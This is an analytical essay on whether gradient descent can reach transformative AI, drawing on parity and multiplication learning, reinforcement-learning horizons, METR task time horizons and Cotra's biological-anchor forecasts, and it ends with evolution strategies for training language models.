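The first and third rows use the same network, so that network had a perfect setting that ordinary training missed. This was clearly an optimisation error rather than a failure to generalise from memorised data, because the model trained on answers alone got only about 1% of its training problems right.

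The failed model got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between. Those four depend on many digits of the numbers being multiplied. For example, the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen products of digit pairs, some of them only through carries. When the researchers changed one digit of the problem, the model's predictions for these four digits did not change as they should have.

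The successful model computed products of digit pairs in its first layer, stored them at earlier positions in the text, and retrieved them in its second layer. Bai and colleagues could read the running sum for each digit (the relevant products plus the carry) from this model's internal values much more accurately than from the failed model's. They then trained a new model with an extra loss for predicting these running sums. It learned to multiply without training on any written working, which is good evidence for their diagnosis.

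They describe the failed model as stuck in a local optimum, which is less certain. Their evidence is that its loss stayed flat for up to 60 passes through the data, but the parity runs show that a flat loss can precede success. Size may also help more than they suggest. They cite a 2-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% as another sign that scaling does not solve the problem, but 95% is far above 1%. However, that model may also have differed in ways other than size.

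*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to how researchers present the problem. Writing the digits in one line separates numbers that long multiplication uses together. In a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The paper describes writing out intermediate steps as only a partial remedy. Both the grid and the extra losses used by Bai and colleagues require a designer who already knows how the task works. Designers have that knowledge for multiplication, but they could also give the model a calculator.

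### How written steps make parity learnable

Written working, or chain of thought, helps with parity because it breaks one large search into many small ones. If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32. But the parity of 32 bits can be computed in 31 steps, each of which combines two values. The first 16 steps combine pairs of the bits that matter, the next eight combine those results, and so on. If the training data include the result of every step, each step has fewer than 100 values to choose from, so the model only has to find the right pair among at most a few thousand.

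In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient step. They also proved that training on final answers alone takes many steps. The second proof lets an adversary choose small errors in the gradient, so it describes a worst case.

Their experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits fit the theory. With 32 hidden positions, the model trained only on final answers made no progress. A model that had to build each step on its own earlier results improved on the intermediate steps but not on the final answers, because one early error ruins all the later steps. Training succeeded when the model received the correct earlier results at each step, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

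*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a better guarantee for learning the parity of all the bits with written steps than without them. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) finds that noisy parity can be learned efficiently when the data include reasoning steps. No efficient method is known for learning it from final answers alone.

The model may not need to keep writing the steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a simplified transformer can learn a parity with written steps and then compute it directly as training removes the steps one at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a similar curriculum. In its example, the answer depends on four of eight bits, so the working has three steps, which training gradually replaces with blanks. As in the multiplication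 study, the model ends at a setting that direct training would have great difficulty finding.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total that returns to zero after reaching a certain number. The more steps of the working they removed, the worse the models did on inputs from a different distribution, apparently because the models had learned shortcuts. They also found that mixing long and short working in the training data could be enough, without a schedule for removing steps.

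All of these methods require someone who already knows the steps. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, the intermediate results reveal which bits matter, and finding those bits is the whole difficulty of the problem. Even the model that checks its own steps learns from a loss that compares them with the correct ones. The results therefore show that gradient descent can train a network to use a method someone has already found, but not that it can find the method from final answers alone.

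### Whether transformative tasks are like parity

Some real problems resemble parity. A nearly correct key to a good cipher produces nonsense, and cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that nobody can learn noisy parity efficiently. In physics, *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) argues that neural networks cannot efficiently learn the distribution of random strings whose bits, written as 1 and −1, always multiply to 1. The argument assumes that this pattern, when hidden among extra random bits, is equally hard to learn wherever its bits are. Barak and colleagues raise the possibility that language and programming tasks contain parity-like parts, but do not settle it.

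A pessimist could argue that science has many such steps. Two ideas may be useless until someone combines them with a third, and an experiment may fail completely because of one wrong condition. Published papers would not help much if they left out how researchers found the combination. In the setting that Abbe and colleagues study, each extra bit in the largest leap multiplies the training steps by d. With 1,000 possible inputs, one extra bit would increase training compute as much as moving from Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis to her medium-horizon one, and a few extra bits would make training infeasible.

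People could not learn a blind parity from examples either. Testing every subset of 50 bits, at one per second, would take about 36 million years. Scientists have still made discoveries, so either those problems offered partial credit or people had better ways to search than guessing whole answers. Partial credit is common in practice. A drug can work weakly, a solar cell can gain half a percentage point of efficiency, and a theory can make roughly correct predictions before anyone finds the right one.

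People solve parity problems with Gaussian elimination, a textbook method. A language model can learn this method from text and write a short program that uses it to find the hidden positions. Its parameters then contain the general method, which gradient descent could learn from worked examples, rather than the answer to one particular parity. The limits on learning parity apply to what gradient descent can put into the parameters from final answers, and do not apply in the same way to what the trained model can work out in use. Noisy parity remains hard even with a computer, but it is equally hard for human researchers, so a transformative model would not have to solve it.

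Parity would be a serious obstacle to transformative AI only if the general skill of doing research had to be learned in one large leap, with no partial version that lowers the loss. The evidence is mostly against this. Students acquire research skills gradually, and textbooks, proofs and computer code contain many of the steps. In Marin's Delphi models, the probability of the right answer rose steadily even while test scores were near chance, so the tested skills did have partial versions that training could build on. But this evidence comes from skills that people have already documented, and it is weaker for research methods that nobody has written down.

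Parity-like problems are therefore more likely to leave gaps in a model's abilities, as with multiplication, than to stop training from working. Tools or better data can fill a gap once developers know about it. If nobody can supply the steps of a skill, the model has to attempt whole problems and learn from its successes, which works only if it sometimes succeeds.

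## Learning long tasks from delayed rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts when nobody can supply the steps of a solution. Gradient descent still adjusts the parameters, but it needs a slope, and a grade of right or wrong doesn't have one. A slight change to one parameter shifts the probabilities of the words in a proof, but it doesn't change whether a given proof is right.

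### The policy gradient

The solution is to take the slope of the success rate. Suppose the model produces attempt y with probability π(y), and the reward r(y) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success rate J is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible attempts. Its slope with respect to a parameter follows in four steps:

1. The reward for a given attempt doesn't depend on the parameter, so the slope of J is the sum of r(y) × (slope of π(y)).
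2. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the slope of π(y) equals π(y) × (slope of log π(y)).
3. The slope of J is therefore the sum of π(y) × r(y) × (slope of log π(y)). This is the average of r(y) × (slope of log π(y)) over the model's own attempts, so a sample of attempts gives an estimate of it.
4. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log π(y) is a sum with one term per token.

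Researchers call this the policy gradient, because a "policy" is a model's way of choosing what to do. When success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, following this gradient amounts to next-word training on the model's own successful attempts. Every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including mistakes that happened to do no harm. Only averaging over many attempts separates the steps that helped from those that didn't.

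The estimate of the slope gets noisier as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has T steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and the only reward is the number of right steps, given at the end. For a parameter that affects a single step, chance variation in the other T − 1 steps is noise. If we subtract the average reward, as most methods do, the noise from one attempt is √(T − 1) times the slope. Averaging over n attempts divides the noise by √n, so reducing it to the size of the slope takes 9 attempts for 10 steps and 99 for 100 steps.

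An all-or-nothing reward is far worse. The table assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole attempt.

| Steps in the task | Success rate at 90% per step | Attempts per success | Success rate at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 38,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴% | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.004% |

Many current methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the spread. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the problem contributes nothing to the training step. With 16 attempts per group and 90% success per step, almost every group contains a success on the 10-step task, but only about one group in 2,400 does on the 100-step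 task. The slope on the 100-step task is therefore usually zero, as it was for the stalled ReLU unit, although a lucky attempt can still start the learning.

Making each step more reliable can make a long task learnable. If the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, a model goes from almost never completing the 100-step task to completing it in about a third of attempts. Correcting errors has the same effect, since a model that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes cuts a 10% error rate to 1%. The model could learn both skills from much shorter tasks.

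### Why Cotra expected long horizons

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed for one useful learning signal. This matches the example with partial credit, where the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, cites a similar result from reinforcement learning theory. With all-or-nothing rewards, the number of attempts can grow much faster than the number of steps, so the formula relies on either partial credit or a model that already succeeds fairly often.

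Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it might take over a wide range of jobs or act as an automated scientist, and both would involve situations missing from its training data. SGD needs far more experience than people do, as AlphaStar showed. She thought this was because people can reason about what a particular piece of information should change, while SGD applies the same rule to every data point.

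She doubted that researchers could write by hand a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. She thought meta-learning was a more likely route, in which SGD finds a parameter setting at which the network itself learns quickly, using an internal process much more sophisticated than SGD. Natural selection similarly tuned animal brains for learning over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. Training would require determining which of two similar models learns better, and if the skill in question takes months to learn, one comparison could take months of subjective experience.

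In Cotra's sketch of such training, copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years, or a model could spend subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result. The hardware would have to run the model far faster than human speed to fit years of experience into hours.

Evolution's feedback was slow partly because animals take months or years to reproduce, whatever skill is being selected for. This weakens the comparison between evolution and machine learning, because a researcher can test two learners against each other in an afternoon by giving both an unfamiliar task. Cotra called generation times a "naive" default for the horizon and thought the true one could be much shorter.

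### The video-game example

Cotra used her video-game learner to check whether long horizons could explain the limited success of meta-learning by 2020. The model is between a bee and a mouse in size, and each data point is an hour of play. The slip in her printed working, which puts 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, makes a large difference:

| Parameters in the formula | Data points | Training FLOP | Cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar |
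|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹, as printed | 1.1 trillion | 4 × 10²⁶ | $3.9 billion |
| 3 × 10⁹, as in her text | 65 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ | $230 million |

Her stated results roughly match the second row. Her point that few would pay so much for a game player holds at either price.

The number of data points is a bigger problem than the cost. At an hour each, 65 billion data points add up to about 7 million years of play. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 blog post about forecasting, argues that a company could not train a model on even a billion video games, partly because that many don't exist. A model that still learns new games quickly must have acquired most of that ability from something else.

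### How training can shorten the horizon

Cotra listed several ways this could happen. People can judge an action before its consequences arrive, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can also imitate experts, so that every word or action gives it a signal about how to handle a long project. A second network may need relatively few human judgements to learn to predict what people would approve of, and it can then provide feedback as often as needed during training.

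Long reasoning can also consist of short steps. A model could learn the steps, combine many of them to reach a good decision, and then learn to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, worked roughly this way. It searched many moves ahead, and its network learned to choose the move that the search selected.

Some skills transfer from short tasks to long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model, trained on arithmetic problems of increasing length, would learn the general rules and solve problems much longer than any in its training data. Other long-horizon behaviour may be so simple that it needs few examples. Suppose a robot needs a million one-second data points to learn to walk, but only ten data points of 10,000 seconds to learn that it should walk left. The average horizon across all its data points is then 1.1 seconds. OpenAI's Dota-playing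 system beat people at games lasting about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

However, even a small share of very long data points can account for most of the training compute. If 1% of a model's data points must each last a year, the average horizon is at least 3.7 days. Cotra also considered a model in which a fraction q of the data has a one-second horizon, a fraction q of the rest has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew q, so this calculation mainly shows that the theory could predict little in advance.

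*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also concludes that a task's horizon is hard to measure. One could fit a scaling law to the task, but this takes many careful experiments, and even leading laboratories have published scaling exponents that later turned out to be wrong. A guess based on the nature of the task is probably too high. For example, running a company seems to involve feedback over months or years, but someone learning to do it gets much of the useful feedback far sooner.

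Pretraining (the initial training on next-word prediction) and curricula of progressively harder tasks make the problem worse. They let a developer do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on the long one, so using the long task's horizon in the formula overestimates the compute. The author calls this a weak conclusion and leaves open whether the formula holds for training directly on the long task. A possible fix is to treat each stage of training separately, with its own horizon.

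### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers now train models much like this. After pretraining a language model on text, they use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way without first showing it worked solutions. The model reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and switched between languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

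A model receives a reward only after it has written a solution, which may run to thousands of tokens. A model that started from random parameters would almost never succeed, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt than their base models (the same models before this training). As k rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model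 solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

Average success can rise while coverage falls. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but has lost the method that worked for B. Its average success on the first attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only A.

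This supports the view that reinforcement learning "sharpens" abilities that pretraining created. But on long tasks, sharpening can produce an ability that is new in practice, even if the base model could already do every step. A model with 90% success per step would need about 10⁴⁶ attempts to complete a 1,000-step task once, so no pass@k experiment would detect the ability. If training on shorter tasks raised its success rate to 99.9% per step, it would complete 37% of the 1,000-step tasks.

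### Replies and conditions

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change their result. In the same year, Liu and colleagues argued that it does. They trained for longer, using a method called ProRL. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they claimed that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had missed even with extensive sampling.

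Later experiments found both patterns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On mathematics tests, coverage usually fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised one model's first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question on average, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

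Those strategies may not have been new, because the base model may already have used them too rarely for the samples to show it. A strategy that the base model uses once in 10,000 attempts would almost never appear in a sample of 16, and would appear in only about 10% of samples of 1,024. If training made the strategy 20 times as common, it would appear in 87% of the larger samples. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage without creating any new ones. The same doubt applies to *KARL* (2026), which reports that an information-searching agent did better in two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did in 16. Sixteen attempts may be too few for this comparison, since Yue and colleagues found that base models often needed more than that to catch up.

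Controlled experiments avoid this doubt by controlling what the model has learned beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning built new combinations of skills if the model had already mastered the separate skills, and otherwise only amplified what the model could already do. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model also needed examples of two-part problems before reinforcement learning could extend its ability to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, the model made no progress, even though it had the separate skills.

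*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for these different results. In experiments with three small models, a model that could carry out every separate step still failed to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training. After training on a modest number of examples of combined steps, it occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved it substantially. This is expected, because the policy gradient provides no learning signal until the first success.

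A curriculum can provide that first success. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers to each problem, picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, and trained the model on a teacher's solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher on average than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This shows that a little help can restart learning where rewards alone have stalled, but the method needs a teacher that can solve the problems, a limitation it shares with the written steps for parity.

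### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate R on new problems of the same kind with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses ten times M gets 91% of the possible gain, and a run that uses a hundred times M gets 99%.

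They fitted the curve to the first half of a run that took 100,000 hours of chip time, and it closely predicted the second half. Many changes to the method made training faster but barely changed the ceiling, A. Others raised the ceiling, including a switch to more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The less precise arithmetic had therefore been limiting every longer run, and more compute would not have revealed the problem.

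Larger models also had higher ceilings. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling applies to one model on one set of problems, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general is about to stop producing gains. Cheng and colleagues found that such curves predict later training well in some subjects and poorly in others.

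### METR's task time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks take skilled people and records how often a model completes them. The model's task time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

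| Model | Date | Task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

If a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, GPT-4's horizon implies an error rate of 18% per minute and a 16-hour horizon implies 0.07%. The assumption is crude, but it predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and AI Futures Project's post gives a measured value of about 15 minutes. So a 60-minute horizon doesn't mean a model is reliable at hour-long work.

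METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The table also does not include a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly in software and have results that are easy to score, whereas many jobs involve vague goals and other people. Human times are uncertain too. By METR's formal definition, the people in its 2025 experiments had a horizon of only about an hour. AI Futures Project attributes this to participants giving up on long tasks.

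AI Futures Project also quotes METR's suggestion that reinforcement learning on task outcomes may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. METR expected such training to keep speeding up progress, but thought the gain might happen only once.

### What long tasks imply about effective horizons

A task time horizon describes what a trained model can do. It can be very different from the effective horizon, which is how much experience the model's training needed per learning signal. These models have been trained mostly on next-word prediction, which gives a signal at every word, or several per subjective second.

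We estimate that reinforcement learning lengthened R1-Zero's average horizon by about 4%, leaving it below one second. A 16,000-token solution takes about an hour of subjective time and earns one reward, so it is one data point with about the same horizon as the video-game example. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so it added about 4% to the model's total experience and almost nothing to the number of data points. If the whole training run had needed hour-long data points, the compute requirement under the formula would have been more than 10,000 times larger.

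Companies have since sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they divide their compute, but even if reinforcement learning used as much as pretraining, the average horizon would only double. After such training, models have completed tasks several hours long, which is good evidence that long tasks don't require equally long effective horizons, at least for software.

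A defender of long horizons could reply that the text contains the results of long-horizon learning. Programmers spent years finding out which designs cause trouble later, and a model can copy their conclusions one word at a time. This imitation is one of Cotra's shortcuts, and it depends on people having written down what they learned. We can therefore infer less from the software evidence about skills such as choosing a research direction, where feedback takes years.

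Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that METR's results rule out Cotra's "seconds" anchor. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours, he reasons, yet they have not become transformative. But Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis is about how often a roughly brain-sized network gets a useful signal in training, and nobody has yet used anything close to the compute it calls for. Alexander's argument would work if the anchor were instead a claim that an AI able to do tasks lasting seconds would be transformative.

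The short-horizon hypothesis would be less plausible if someone trained such a network with short signals and it fell well short, or if models could do long tasks only after training dominated by equally long data points. METR's results fit neither case and make the hypothesis more plausible, because models trained mostly on short signals have learned to do work that lasts hours. Alexander has a stronger case when he doubts the anchor based on years. Most human projects take less time or divide into shorter parts, and a series of employees who each stay for less than a year can still do valuable work.

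### Whether SGD has produced fast learners

Cotra's argument for long horizons depended more on fast learning than on long tasks. In-context learning, in which a model learns from its input while its parameters stay fixed, is the clearest case of SGD finding a setting that learns by itself. A language model given a few invented words and their meanings in its input can use them correctly in its next sentence. SGD would need an update, and probably many examples, to store those words in the parameters.

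Next-word training rewards this ability without any special design. A novel's first page introduces characters who appear in no other text, and a model that picks up their names and habits there predicts the later pages better, which lowers its loss. Each word near the end of a long document therefore tests how well the model has learned from everything before it. The feedback is immediate, whereas in evolution it came only after a whole lifetime of use.

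In 2020 Cotra did not think this was enough. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but only the kind of task that a person could do from the description alone, usually in under a minute. She thought this limit might be due to short horizons as well as the small size of the models.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is close to her video-game example. It puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The foundation reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra's score was on the standard harness, the software that connects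 every model to the games in the same way.

The March score shows that large-scale pretraining had not been enough. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, as much as Cotra's video-game learner, and the models that scored below 1% three years later had almost certainly used more. The change within the next six months may have come from Astra becoming a better learner in general, or from its developers training it on many similar games, which would have made the test games less unfamiliar than they looked. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to distinguish between these explanations. Both probably contributed, and neither would have required 65 billion hour-long games.

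The harness that raised Astra's score to 99.9% uses OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in its input, so the system's handling of memory accounted for much of the remaining gap. Memory matters for the kind of learning Cotra had in mind. A new employee remembers what she learned last month, but a model with fixed parameters loses what it learned once that information leaves its input, unless the surrounding software saves it in notes. Puzzle games take far less time than learning a profession, so they do not test whether notes and a long input are an adequate substitute for months of experience.

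## How the answer changes forecast dates

Cotra's weights let us calculate how her forecast would change if we knew whether gradient descent was enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her original forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The forecast in each case

Cotra gave a combined 80% to the five hypotheses that need less computation than the evolution anchor. If gradient descent is enough, these five share all the probability, so we divide each weight by 0.8. If it isn't, only the evolution anchor and "none of these" remain, and they get half each because both started with 10%.

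| Hypothesis | If gradient descent is enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 6.25% | – |
| Short-horizon neural network | 25% | – |
| Genome anchor | 12.5% | – |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 37.5% | – |
| Long-horizon neural network | 18.75% | – |
| Evolution anchor | – | 50% |
| None of these | – | 50% |

Complete certainty that gradient descent works would bring the median date forward by only about five years. The median compute requirement would stay within the medium-horizon hypothesis and move only towards its lower end. The rough date estimate assumes that all of the 50% probability by 2052 comes from the five hypotheses that require the least compute. Dividing by 0.8 raises that probability to 62.5%, and a straight line between Cotra's figures for 2031 and 2052 puts the new median at about 2047.

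The opposite answer has a much larger effect. Cotra takes "none of these" to mean no transformative AI this century, so that outcome has at least a 50% chance in the right-hand column. In the remaining cases, transformative AI doesn't arrive until somebody can afford as much computation as evolution used.

The right-hand column is too pessimistic for some of the cases it covers, because Cotra's 20% also includes the possibility that the computation estimates are merely too low. If a transformative model needed ten times as much computation as the long-horizon estimate, gradient descent would still find it, and the delay would be a year or two at recent rates of growth in computation.

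### How much the evidence since 2020 should change the 20%

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence since 2020 is five times as likely if one of the five lower-compute hypotheses is right as if none of them is. The odds that one of them is right were 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Multiplying by five makes them 20 to 1, so the probability that none is right falls from 20% to one in 21, or about 5%. The table also shows the result for a sceptic who starts with a one-third probability of success, which Cotra thought somebody could defend.

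| How many times likelier the evidence is if the method works | Chance that it doesn't, starting from 20% | Starting from 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 29% |
| 10 | 2% | 17% |

The growth of training runs alone does not justify a ratio of five. Suppose gradient descent has a limit that is equally likely to appear at any order of magnitude between 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-3, and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If the largest runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, they covered only four of those 11.5 orders of magnitude. There would be about a 65% chance that they had not reached the limit, so not having seen one supports a ratio of only about 1.5.

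The abilities of the trained models are stronger evidence. Since 2020, models have learned unfamiliar games, the kind of fast learning that Cotra found missing that year, and have completed hours of software work. They did this with far less computation than her neural network hypotheses call for. These results would be surprising if SGD could not find settings that produce such abilities, and a further factor of two or three seems reasonable.

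Together these give a ratio between three and five, which would reduce the 20% to between 5% and 8%. A ratio of ten is harder to defend because some of the gains came from methods that developers added after 2020, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, whereas Cotra's figure is about 2020 methods. The tests are also much shorter than the months of learning that worried her.

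Under the same rough assumption as before, reducing the chance of failure from 20% to 5% raises the chance of transformative AI by 2052 from 50% to about 60% and moves the median to about 2048. The evidence changes a sceptic's forecast more. A sceptic who starts with a one-third chance of success has a forecast of 21% for 2052, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of five raises it to 45%.

### What it would cost to match evolution

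Cotra's evolution anchor puts a price on the case where researchers have no search method better than natural selection. She derived it as follows:

1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. She took the average ancestor to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs roughly 10⁴ FLOP per second.
3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
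4. Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second in total, close to the figure for the worms. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of this period, so human brains add little to the total.

Researchers could probably use less computation than evolution did. The number of worms depends on how many the environment can feed, and an efficient search might need far fewer. Natural selection also gives noisy feedback, since a well-adapted animal can die in an accident, while researchers could test directly for the ability they want. Cotra left the median at 10⁴¹ anyway, partly to make up for computation she had left out.

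*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several attempts to include those costs. In one, Ege Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer. He started from the energy the planet receives in a year and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, then made large reductions for inefficiency. This gave 10³⁶ FLOP per year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective gives 10⁴⁵ as Cotra's anchor, but hers was 10⁴¹.

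| Approach | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Earth's energy, converted at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra's count of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |
| Earth's energy, starting from the physical minimum | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's count, with the largest correction for luck | 10⁴⁷ |
| Every atom in people, other life and the environment | 10⁶⁰ |

The correction for luck is necessary if intelligence rarely evolves, because people can only observe a history that produced them, even if a million similar planets produced nothing intelligent. Erdil put the correction at up to a factor of a million, but argued that no correction is needed if the relevant abilities all appeared in the last 10 million years.

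Simulating an environment may also take a lot of computation. The blogger Nuño Sempere suggested Minecraft as an environment that needs little, and running it for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, one copy of the game could not hold 10²¹ worms. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as simulating its nervous system, the anchor would rise to 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

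### Training language models without gradients

Evolution strategies are a practical form of gradient-free search. The method makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's parameters at random and measures how well each copy performs. It then moves the original network's parameters towards the changes that helped, giving more weight to those that helped most.

For the two-parameter network from earlier, four measurements of the loss are enough to find the direction of gradient descent without calculus. At w = 0, b = 0, the loss is 17. Raising both parameters by 0.1 gives a loss of 14.965, and lowering both gives 19.165, so the loss falls at a rate of 21 in the direction (1, 1). Raising w and lowering b gives 16.505, and the reverse gives 17.505, so the loss falls at a rate of 5 in the direction (1, −1). The average of 21 × (1, 1) and 5 × (1, −1) is (13, 8), which is exactly the direction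 in which gradient descent would move.

The computation needed to estimate the gradient from random copies grows with the size of the network. With N copies and d parameters, the error in the estimate is about √(d/N) times the size of the gradient. For Cotra's network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes about 300 trillion copies per step. Gradient descent computes every slope with about as much computation as running three copies. If every step needed such an accurate estimate, the medium-horizon requirement would rise by a factor of 10¹⁴ to about 3 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, far above the evolution anchor.

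The compute actually needed can be much lower, because an error does little harm if it lies in a direction that barely affects the loss. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per step. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

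| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

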